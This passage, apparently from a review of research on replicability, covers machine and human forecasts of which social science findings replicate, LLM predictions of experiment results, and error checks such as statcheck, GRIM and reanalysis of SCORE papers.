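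Nobody has tried to replicate most of those papers, so most of the estimates cannot be checked. The averages for subfields could be roughly right if the model's errors cancel out, but errors tied to a paper's vocabulary would not cancel out. In the 2015 psychology project, social psychology studies replicated about half as often as cognitive psychology studies. A model trained on those outcomes could learn to give a lower score to any paper that uses the language of social psychology, even a sound one. Such a model would be a poor guide for an author or reviewer assessing a single manuscript.

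### SCORE's three machine systems

SCORE paid three teams to build automated systems, and each team reported encouraging early results. Pennsylvania State University's Synthetic Markets is a prediction market in which all the traders are programs. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts 41 features from a paper. Seven are statistical, such as p-values and sample size. The other 34 describe the paper's citations, authors, journal, subject and funding.
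2. Each trading program represents one older paper with a recorded replication outcome. If that paper's claim replicated, the program buys only "will replicate" contracts. If it failed, the program buys only "will not replicate" contracts.
3. A program buys when the new paper's features are close enough to those of its own paper. How close they must be depends on the current price.
4. The final price of a "will replicate" contract is the predicted probability.

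During training, the developers delete the programs that lose money and add altered copies of the profitable ones, so the population of traders gradually improves.

Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work*, tested a prototype of such a market on 192 papers from five well-known replication projects. It was right on 89% of the 68 papers it scored. It did not score the other 124 because too few of its programs had been trained on similar papers. Withholding a score when there is too little information can be useful, but the 89% is not comparable with the accuracy of a judge who has to assess every claim. Random guesses on the remaining papers would have brought the market's overall accuracy to about 64%.

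According to Cohen's *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science*, the University of Southern California's MACROSCORE team built a knowledge graph, a network that records how things are connected, from data on more than 250 million papers. The graph showed who wrote each paper and which papers cited it. The team then added details from inside the papers, such as sample sizes and effect sizes. Jay Pujara, who led the project, said that combining the two kinds of information worked much better than using either alone. The project's outline, *Scoring Scientific Research*, also included plans to draw on social media and to protect the scores against researchers trying to game them.

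The third system, A+, came from TwoSix Technologies. It probably grew out of the system that Gelman and colleagues had described, since James Gentile, who led A+, was one of those colleagues. The earlier system took a PDF, labelled each passage as introduction, methods, results and so on, and extracted details such as how many participants the researchers had excluded and why. It then linked each experiment to its own evidence, so that a small sample in one experiment would not count against another. It also measured how readable the writing was and how positive it sounded.

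Gelman and colleagues reported that a prediction model was right on 10 of 11 psychology papers. With so few papers, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%, and predicting that every paper would fail to replicate would have been right on 7. The system had extracted much more from each paper, but the model used only the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size, so the test didn't show whether analysing the text in such detail helped.

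The final results were much worse than these early tests suggested. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the three systems "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". The Center for Open Science concluded that earlier reports of success with machine methods deserve some caution. Andrew Tyner, who led the replication study, told The New York Times that the AI predictions were "still not that impressive", though he thought they might have some value.

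### Why learning from experts may have failed

One possible reason is that the developers designed all three systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim and only afterwards compared the scores with replication outcomes. This was practical because SCORE's forecasters had assessed thousands of claims, while replication outcomes were scarce and arrived late. The approach also had a precedent, since Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a simple model of experts' judgments could outperform the experts.

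Rajtmajer and colleagues describe a modest fit between the systems' scores and the range of human judgments. A system that only partly matches imperfect experts can lose most of the useful information in their forecasts. If experts have an AUC of 0.76 and a system's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their forecasts, the system's AUC will be only about 0.63. With a correlation of 0.3, it will be about 0.58. Both figures assume that the system picks up the experts' insights and mistakes in equal proportion, that half of the claims replicate, and that the scores follow a bell curve. With only a few dozen outcomes, either result would be hard to tell apart from guessing.

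A system trained on experts' forecasts might also copy their mistakes about whole disciplines and miss their doubts about particular experiments. SCORE's forecasters, for example, wrongly expected economics to have the highest replication rate. Software can easily detect a paper's discipline, but an expert's reasons for distrusting a particular experiment are much harder to extract from a list of citations and sample sizes.

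This is consistent with Goldberg's result. A model can outperform experts by applying their own rule more consistently, but only if it has the information the rule uses. SCORE's forecasters could read and discuss the whole paper, while Synthetic Markets used 41 numbers, most of them unrelated to the study's design.

The human forecasters did clearly better than guessing, so the failure doesn't show that papers contain too little information to predict replications. Training on expert opinion might still work, because more capable systems might copy the experts' reasoning more accurately. But they would need replication outcomes to learn where the experts are wrong.

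### Markets shared by people and programs

The Penn State group also tried combining programs with people. In April 2023, Chakravorti and colleagues had 97 researchers trade alongside programs of the same kind as in Synthetic Markets. Both traded on the 30 claims the group had kept for testing, in one 12-hour online event per field. The researchers received the papers two days in advance and had $25 to trade on each claim. They could keep the money from one of the five claims in an event, which the organisers picked at random, so they had a reason to trade carefully on all five.

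Each program had $500, enough to keep trading for the full 12 hours. The team adjusted the market's settings to balance the influence of people and programs. For economics, sociology and psychology, the team also ran markets with people only. SCORE had not yet published the outcomes, so nobody could look them up.

Of the 30 claims, 17 replicated. The published prices and outcomes give the following scores:

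| Market | Right, all 30 claims | Brier score, all 30 | Right, 15 claims in three fields | Brier score, those 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
| People and programs | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
| People only | Not run | Not run | 9 or 10 | 0.244 or 0.208 |

The people-only row has two versions because the published results for one sociology claim are inconsistent. They list a price of 0.23 but also a prediction that the claim would replicate.

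These totals don't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that the mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed both alternatives. The mixed markets were right on one claim fewer than the programs alone, and their Brier score was only 0.003 better. Someone who knew only that 17 of the 30 claims had replicated, and gave every claim a 57% chance, would also have scored 0.246. On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, the markets with only people did best, though the difference is too small to rule out luck.

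A more basic problem is that the programs predicted success for all 30 claims, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76, so beating them is weak evidence that a mixed market works. A group review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, pointed this out. The reviewers, who used several AI models to help them, compared the programs to a judge who gives every claim the same answer. That comparison is slightly too harsh, because the programs' prices tended to be higher for claims that replicated, with an AUC of about 0.62. The mixed markets' AUC was about 0.65. But with 30 claims, each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so both are consistent with guessing.

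Combining human and AI traders could make predictions for individual claims better or worse. In political science, people lowered the price of one claim from 0.66 to 0.49, and it failed to replicate. In marketing, they lowered the prices of three claims below 0.50, but two of them replicated. For one psychology claim that failed to replicate, the price reached 0.17 when people traded alone but ended at 0.57 in the mixed market.

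More training data from a field might not make the programs' predictions in that field more accurate. Psychology supplied 252 of the 402 training outcomes, yet the programs made larger errors there than in any other field. The programs couldn't follow an argument or question a method, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well people would do alongside a current language model.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

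The Center for Open Science opened its public competition in 2025 to find out whether newer methods could do better. Teams could use any automated method, including language models and AI agents. They started with 300 curated outcomes from FORRT's database as training data. For each new claim, the Center supplied details of the article, the result replicators had chosen to test, and the effect size and p-value if available. Teams could also obtain the full papers.

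One claim in the first round was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. Teams received the sentence reporting the result, an effect size (f² = 0.11) and a p-value of 0.006. They had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate in new data.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
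| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | Not reported |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | Not reported |
| Top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The last row compares the replication rates of the claims that teams rated highest and lowest. The counts of teams below 0.25 use only each team's best set of predictions, which makes the results look a little better.

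The Round 1 predictions contained almost no information. In Center for Open Science data, about half of the claims replicated whether teams had given them a low or a high probability. Under those conditions, answering 50% every time gives the best expected Brier score, 0.25. The Center for Open Science observed that it also costs much less than building an AI system. If a team's probabilities are typically 15 points away from 50% and unrelated to the outcomes, its score will be about 0.25 + 0.15², or 0.27.

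This was a surprisingly bad result, since teams had the p-values that had been so useful to Altmejd and colleagues. One possible explanation is that p-values are less informative in SCORE, where many claims come from large surveys or economic data rather than laboratory experiments. In a survey of thousands of people, even a tiny difference can produce a very low p-value, and whether it appears again may depend more on the choice of country, year or statistical model.

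Predictions improved a lot in Round 2. About 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones. The probabilities were also much closer to the actual replication rates, although claims given very low probabilities still replicated more often than predicted, and those given very high probabilities less often. Teams' probabilities for claims that replicated overlapped a lot with those for claims that didn't, centring on about 60% and 50% respectively.

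The obvious difference from the first round was the training data. The Center released its 132 outcomes after round 1, so teams could learn from claims that SCORE had selected and tested in the same way as the new ones. FORRT's library is not a representative sample, so it may be less useful for predicting whether such claims will replicate. But seven of the 15 teams were new, and returning teams had time to improve their methods, so the training data may not be the only reason for the better results.

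Some of the improvement could also have come from SCORE testing several claims from some papers. If two claims from one paper ended up in different rounds, teams in the second round would have known the first claim's result, which would have been a strong clue about the other. The Center doesn't say in its accounts of the two rounds whether it kept claims from the same paper in the same round.

The third round used health behaviour outcomes from a separate project on more recent papers, so it tested whether the systems could handle a new source. They could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones, since claims in the top-rated fifth replicated about twice as often as those in the bottom fifth. This suggests that the second round's success was not specific to SCORE. The evidence is limited, however, because each fifth contained only about eight claims and all 15 teams rated the same 41.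 If the teams mostly agreed, a few claims could account for much of the difference.

Calibration was worse than in round 2. The Center for Open Science offers three possible reasons:

- Teams may have expected a replication rate similar to the 52% and 55% of the earlier rounds, when the actual rate was 46%.
- The outcomes came from a different project.
- With only 41 claims, chance has a large effect on calibration.

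The first reason can explain only a small part of the decline. If a team's probabilities were 9 points too high on average but otherwise accurate, its Brier score would rise by 0.09², or about 0.008. That could raise a score from 0.245 to 0.253, but the Center describes several teams' scores as relatively high. Overconfidence probably mattered more, because the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate did so far less often than predicted. Bad luck may also have contributed. Every team was scored on the same outcomes, so a few surprising results could have worsened many teams' scores at once.

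### How the Challenge compares with human forecasts

The Center for Open Science reports in its preprint on the first two rounds that the top models are "in line with or ahead of" earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on the comparison set. SCORE's forecasters and machine systems had assessed the programme's claims years before the Challenge. This result is the best evidence so far that AI systems can match human forecasters at predicting replications, and it is a clear advance on SCORE's machine systems.

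The top models' scores are weaker evidence that AI systems are better than experts, because choosing models after the outcomes are known favours those that were lucky. The median model's AUC of 0.66 is a fairer measure of a typical system's performance. For one model tested on 130 claims, an AUC of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.75. The 0.76 for human forecasters is even less precise, because it comes from 37 outcomes.

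Challenge teams could also study 132 SCORE outcomes before the second round, while SCORE's forecasters predicted without learning how any of the earlier claims had turned out. Experts might have done better if they had practised on the same outcomes. But software can apply what it learns from them to thousands of papers with little extra effort, which a group of experts cannot do.

In its accounts of the three rounds, the Center for Open Science gives scores but doesn't explain how the leading teams produced them. It requires every team to publish a description of its methods after the competition. A language model that notices weak experimental designs could score about as well as a simple formula based on p-values. The difference matters for peer review because only the language model could tell an author what to fix. The Center planned to publish a fuller analysis in autumn 2026, including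 a comparison with SCORE's automated predictions.

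## Can AI predict the results of experiments that have not been reported?

Language models can predict the results of many social science experiments from the design alone. In the largest test on surveys, GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts. In a test on economics experiments, newer models predicted results clearly better than simple rules did, but the test did not include human forecasters.

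### How predicting a result differs from judging one

Someone judging whether a study will replicate has seen its result and must decide whether to believe it, while a model predicting the result is given only the plan. Vu and Faridani's statistical model could not make that prediction, because it needs a p-value and a plan doesn't have one. But someone who knows a lot about students might predict the marks in the timetable study well and still be poor at spotting a weak study.

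Outcomes of new experiments are also much easier to collect than replication results, so researchers can score thousands of predictions without paying for a replication. But a reported result may be a fluke or an exaggeration. A model that has learned what a field's published results usually look like could predict new ones well and still reproduce the field's mistakes. This risk is lower when researchers register an experiment in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

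Most of these tests have the AI predict the size of an effect, so they need different scores from the ones used for replication. The correlation between predicted and reported effects shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. A model that predicted twice the size of every effect would have a perfect correlation of 1. The prediction error, the gap between the predicted and the reported effect, would reveal the problem.

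### Two tests from 2024

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, an early test in neuroscience. For each of 200 test cases, neuroscientists took an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the results to a different but plausible outcome, leaving the background and methods alone. The task was to pick the real abstract.

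The researchers measured each version's perplexity instead of asking the models which abstract was real. Perplexity is higher when a model gives the words of a text a lower probability, so the researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item raised the human figure to 66.2%. A model with extra training on neuroscience papers reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

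The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. But recognising the real abstract is easier than predicting a result from a plan. Researchers write the background section after they know their results, and their wording may hint at them. The human score is an average of individual scores, and pooling people's answers would probably have raised it.

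*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) later trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and they also excelled at BrainBench. A model can therefore score well without reading anything like a scientist does, perhaps by picking up statistical patterns in how the parts of an abstract fit together.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked forecasters to predict effect sizes from an experiment that was still unpublished. In that experiment, 7,665 people in 23 countries rated a man or woman who had responded to an incident at work with or without anger. They rated the person on six characteristics, including warmth and competence. The forecasters predicted how much anger changed each rating for each combination of the rater's gender and the rated person's gender, which made 24 effects.

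| Forecasts, averaged within each group | Correlation with results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 runs | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| University participants, first group | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| University participants, second group | 0.84 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 matched the researchers, but the high correlations overstate the skill involved. Gender had little effect, so a forecaster mostly needed to know which of the six ratings anger changes most. People from a university subject pool predicted this as well as the researchers did, but their much larger errors show that they were worse at predicting the sizes of the effects.

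### Simulating the participants

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a far broader test in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Their method has three steps:

1. The researchers give GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, together with the message that one group in the experiment read and the survey question that followed.
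2. GPT-4 estimates how that person would answer. The researchers repeat this for many different people and for every version of the message.
3. They average the simulated answers for each version. The difference between two averages is the predicted effect.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the analysis by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. It should have been lower for these studies if the model had been recalling published results. The *Nature* paper also found that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the training cutoff.

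GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The team also tested it on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study, notes that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. People and models making different mistakes could explain this. On BrainBench, for example, test cases that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others (a correlation of 0.75) but not especially hard for people (0.15).

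GPT-4's main weakness was that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher could use its predictions to tell which of two messages would work better, but not whether the difference was large enough to matter. Anyone who planned an experiment around a doubled effect would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed. If the exaggeration is consistent, halving every prediction would correct it.

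Predictions also seem to be weaker for more complicated effects. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions also replicated least often in Altmejd and colleagues' data, so some of the interactions GPT-4 missed may never have been real. In economic field experiments, which test treatments in everyday settings, models have predicted poorly on topics such as gender, ethnicity and social norms, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025).

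More training on real participants' answers may help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small open model on individual answers drawn from a collection of 210 past experiments. On experiments it had not seen, its predicted answers were 26% closer to the distribution of real answers than the original model's.

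### Forecasting new economics experiments

The most recent evidence covers newer models and experiments outside surveys. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used the plans researchers post in public registries before running a study. AI models turned each plan into specific questions without seeing the eventual paper. One question was how much a set of minimum-order offers would change the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something. Six models then forecast the answers without internet access, and Vivalt compared the forecasts with results that first appeared in 2026.

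The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The benchmark in the table predicts that every effect in a paper will equal the average effect in the other papers. Errors are in standard deviations.

| Error | GPT-6 Astra | Average of other papers |
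|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Mean squared error | 0.021 | 0.035 |

On the timetable exam, where a standard deviation is 10 marks, a typical error would be about half a mark for Astra and 0.8 marks for the benchmark. The benchmark gets this close because most effects in the sample are small. Predicting zero every time gives a mean squared error of only 0.040, and Astra's is roughly half that. Part of Astra's remaining error is unavoidable because the reported effects contain sampling error. Where Vivalt could estimate this sampling error, it made up nearly 40% of Astra's squared error.

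These models exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 had. For every extra mark that Astra predicted, the reported effect was about 0.86 marks larger on average, whereas the figure for a model that doubles every effect would be about 0.5. However, the experiments were different, and Vivalt asked the models for the effects directly instead of having them simulate participants. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

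A paper released after a model's cutoff can still have leaked earlier, for instance in a seminar abstract or a newspaper interview. Vivalt checked for this in several ways:

- She searched for earlier disclosures and excluded a paper if any of its findings had been public before the test period.
- She asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, but they did recognise some from papers she had excluded.
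- She removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, up to about half of the sample. If leaks explained the good scores, the advantage should have disappeared, but every model still beat the benchmark.

Some plans also contained results from pilot studies. The plan for an experiment on nursing home admissions, for example, listed racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in the homes' responses. Leaving out such papers removed most of the questions, but Astra's mean squared error rose only to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the benchmark.

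The questions may still have been easier than average. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Her software also generated 14,103 questions, most of which had no matching result in the paper. More importantly, Vivalt did not ask economists the same questions, so we cannot tell from the study whether Astra is better than they are. In another comparison, older economics experiments were each predicted from all the other studies of the same treatment and outcome. The squared error of these predictions was 0.035 after adjusting for the larger effects in the older data, but with so few papers the difference from Astra's error could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

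### General forecasting questions

AI is now roughly level with the best human forecasters on general questions, such as those about prices, politics or sport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a live contest, which avoids the problem of old forecasts. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but the margin was far from significant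 (p = 0.935).

These results may not carry over to experiments, which measure what difference a treatment makes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if some condition were met when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Using predictions to check published findings

A prediction made without seeing the result can help a judge decide how far to believe it. Suppose a model reads the plan of the timetable study and predicts a gain of 1 mark, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1.5 marks. The study then reports 4 marks, with a standard error of about 1.4. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true effect is:

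**Estimate = prediction + w × (reported effect − prediction)**

**w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)**

Here s is the uncertainty of the prediction and e is the standard error of the study. In this case w is 2.25/(2.25 + 2), or 0.53, so the estimate is 1 + 0.53 × 3, or 2.6 marks. The judge can then calculate the chance that a replication with 230 students per group would succeed:

| Model's prediction | Best estimate after the study | Chance of replicating |
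|---|---|---|
| 4 marks | 4.0 marks | 94% |
| 1 mark | 2.6 marks | 71% |
| −1 mark | 1.6 marks | 45% |

A surprising result is therefore less likely to replicate, but far from certain to fail. A rule that flagged every result outside the model's 80% range would flag about 20 in every 100 even if all of them were sound. Some surprising findings are true and important, so a flag is a better reason to repeat a study than to reject it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proposes using simulations to choose which published effects to replicate first.

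A result that matches a model's prediction may still fail to replicate. If small studies in a field routinely exaggerate effects, a model trained on them may predict exaggerated effects and not flag them as surprising. The method also needs a model that was not trained on the paper or any discussion of it, which rules out most published research for current models.

There is little evidence yet on how well such flags work. Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess whether predictions could identify effects that need replicating. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) compared results from simulated participants with 14 known replication outcomes, and its best model had an F1 score of 77%. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so predicting success every time would score about 78%, if F1 is calculated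 for the successes. A more direct test would be to repeat some of the 2026 economics experiments that Vivalt's models predicted badly, along with some they predicted well.

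## What can be checked without collecting new data?

Some errors are visible in a paper's own numbers, and others appear when someone reruns the analysis on the original data. Neither check needs new participants, so both are faster and cheaper than replication. In the largest count, about half of psychology papers contained a p-value that did not match the statistics beside it. Analysts who reran the analyses in SCORE papers could not get even approximately the original results for about a quarter of the papers.

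### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

Psychology papers usually report a test in a short standard form, such as "t(28) = 1.98, p = .04". The t is the test statistic, which compares the size of a difference with its standard error. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size (30 people in two groups give 28). These two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it.

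Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a free program called statcheck to do this for whole articles:

1. The program converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), like the one above, and extracts the test statistic, the degrees of freedom and the p-value.
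3. It recomputes the p-value, assuming a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction.
4. It compares the reported and recomputed p-values, allows for rounding, and flags a mismatch as an inconsistency. If the mismatch also moves the result across the 0.05 threshold, it is a gross inconsistency.

In the example, the recomputed p-value is about .058. Before rounding, t could have been anything from 1.975 to 1.985, which gives p-values between .057 and .058. None of these rounds to .04, so statcheck flags the result. It labels this a gross inconsistency because .04 is statistically significant and .058 is not. If the article mentions one-sided tests, statcheck also tries half the recomputed p-value, but .029 does not match .04 either.

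The allowance for rounding can change whether a result passes. A paper that reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" passes, even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, because the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498.

A flag does not show which number is wrong. If the t in the first example is a typo for 2.15, then p = .04 is correct and the result is significant. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, typing 1.203 instead of 12.03 produces a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is right.

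### How common are these errors?

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals, and it extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Seven earlier counts, mostly in psychology, had found inconsistencies in 10% to 63% of articles. The rate of errors per article did not rise between 1985 and 2013, and may have fallen slightly.

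The errors tended to favour positive findings. Among p-values reported as significant, 1.56% were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Some authors may round p-values down on purpose, as about 20% of psychologists admitted doing in a survey. Others may check a welcome result less carefully, or journals may be more likely to publish papers whose mistakes produce significance. The overall effect was small, since 76.6% of the reported p-values were significant and 74.4% of the recomputed ones were.

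*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports a more recent count, made by people instead of statcheck. Sixty-seven teams checked 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025, and found statistical reporting or documentation problems in 32.8% of them. That category is broader than mismatched p-values, so the figure does not show whether such mismatches have become rarer.

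### False alarms and missed errors

Critics of statcheck object that it flags correct results. Schmidt points out in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the program cannot handle corrected p-values. Suppose a researcher makes five comparisons and multiplies each p-value by five to allow for the extra chances of a fluke (a Bonferroni correction). A result with p = .01 is then reported as p = .05. This is good practice, but statcheck recalculates the p-value as .01 and flags a mismatch.

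Nuijten and colleagues considered corrections for multiple testing a minor problem for statcheck, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". But there are many other corrections, and authors do not always name the one they used. The team also compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Of the 56 results that statcheck flagged in those articles, 11 were p-values that the authors had corrected for multiple testing. Another 11 were reported as "p = .000", which statcheck counts as an error because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. The two methods agreed well on gross inconsistencies (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on inconsistencies in general (0.76).

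In the same comparison, the program also missed many results. It read only 67.5% of those that people had extracted, mostly because authors had put the others in tables or inserted another number before the p-value. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) tested the program on 187 short strings of text. It failed to read results with a semicolon instead of a comma, or with a comma in a large number, as in "t(1,234) = 5.6". It also mistook other statistics for a chi-square test, including R², a common measure of how well a model fits. Böschen recommends not using the program at all.

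Böschen made up these strings, so they show how statcheck can fail but not how often it fails in real papers. According to Springer Nature Communities' *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, Nuijten has acknowledged that the program does not reliably extract every result. A false alarm wastes a minute for an author checking a manuscript, but it matters more when someone publishes the flags or uses them to rate papers. In 2016 the German Psychological Society raised concerns that the program's error rates were unknown, and the developers replied that year in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*.

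Some journals now run statcheck on manuscripts before publication. In *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts used more than 7,000 articles to compare two journals that had adopted the program, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. Both inconsistencies overall and those that changed whether a result was significant fell considerably faster at the journals using statcheck.

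The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, and those that did may have been improving in other ways. Authors could also have changed how they wrote their results so that statcheck no longer read the faulty ones. Still, the simplest explanation is that authors correct mistakes when someone points them out before publication. If so, ordinary peer review had been letting these mistakes through.

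### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) checks averages and can be done by hand. If people answer a question with whole numbers, such as a rating from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean of n answers must be a multiple of 1/n.

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.48 for whole-number ratings from 28 people. That mean is impossible because the ratings would have to add up to 3.48 × 28 = 97.44, which is not a whole number. The nearest possible totals, 97 and 98, give means of 3.46 and 3.50.

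A larger sample has more possible means, so more mistakes go undetected. There are 100 two-decimal means from 3.00 to 3.99, and a sample of n people can produce only n of them when n is below 100.

| People | Gap between possible means | Two-decimal means that are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 28 | 0.036 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.011 | 10% |
| 100 or more | 0.01 or less | None |

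With 100 students per group, GRIM can't check the timetable study's means unless the study reports them to three decimals. For scales that average several questions, GRIM stops working at smaller sample sizes. If 28 people each answer four questions, the overall mean is a multiple of 1/112, so every two-decimal value is possible.

Nick Brown and James Heathers, who introduced the GRIM test in 2016, applied it to 71 psychology papers. About half contained at least one impossible mean. Some of these were probably harmless. If one of the 28 people skipped the question and the paper did not mention it, the mean of 3.48 becomes possible, since 94/27 is 3.48. GRIM is also harder to automate than statcheck. According to Springer Nature Communities, someone has to decide whether the answers were whole numbers and find the right sample size, which may appear only once, pages before the mean.

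Two related tests use the standard deviation as well. GRIMMER, by Jordan Anaya, uses the fact that the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. If 28 people have a mean of 3.50, for example, their standard deviation can be 1.20 or 1.23 but not 1.21. SPRITE, by Heathers and colleagues, searches for sets of answers that would produce the reported mean and standard deviation. If the reported numbers are possible only when, say, many people gave the most extreme answer, that is a reason to ask the authors for their data.

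### Rerunning the original analysis

A paper can pass all of these tests and still report the wrong numbers. Finding such mistakes requires the data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 SCORE papers. Only 24% of the papers had data that their authors had posted or sent on request. The share was 54% in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

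For some of the other papers, the team could rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census. Analysts then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers. A reproduction was precise if every number matched. It was approximate if effects and other statistics came within 15% of the original values and p-values within .05. The final figures, from the Center for Open Science, are:

| Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
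|---|---|---|
| All 143 | 54% | 74% |
| Authors shared data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Analysts rebuilt the dataset | 11% | 38% |

The approximate standard is generous. In a large study, a result whose p-value rises from .04 to .08 can pass even though it is no longer significant, because the underlying test statistic changes by just under 15%. A failure also does not always mean that the paper is wrong. Miske and colleagues counted seven papers as failures because the materials were too incomplete to finish the analysis. Analysts who had to rebuild a dataset may also have kept different records than the authors did.

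The *Psychological Science* teams found a similar pattern. They could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Authors often leave out the steps in between, such as removing participants and constructing variables. The teams found at least one coding or reporting problem in about 63% of articles. Most of these articles had only minor problems, but about a quarter of all articles had one that could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation.

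The teams also compared articles with their preregistered plans. Of 50 articles with a preregistered study, 42 departed from the plan, and 17 of those disclosed none of the changes.

### Other reasonable analyses

Robustness tests check whether a result depends on one debatable choice in the analysis, which can happen even when the analysis contains no mistakes. For each of 100 papers, SCORE's robustness team gave at least five analysts the same data and question and let them decide how to answer it.

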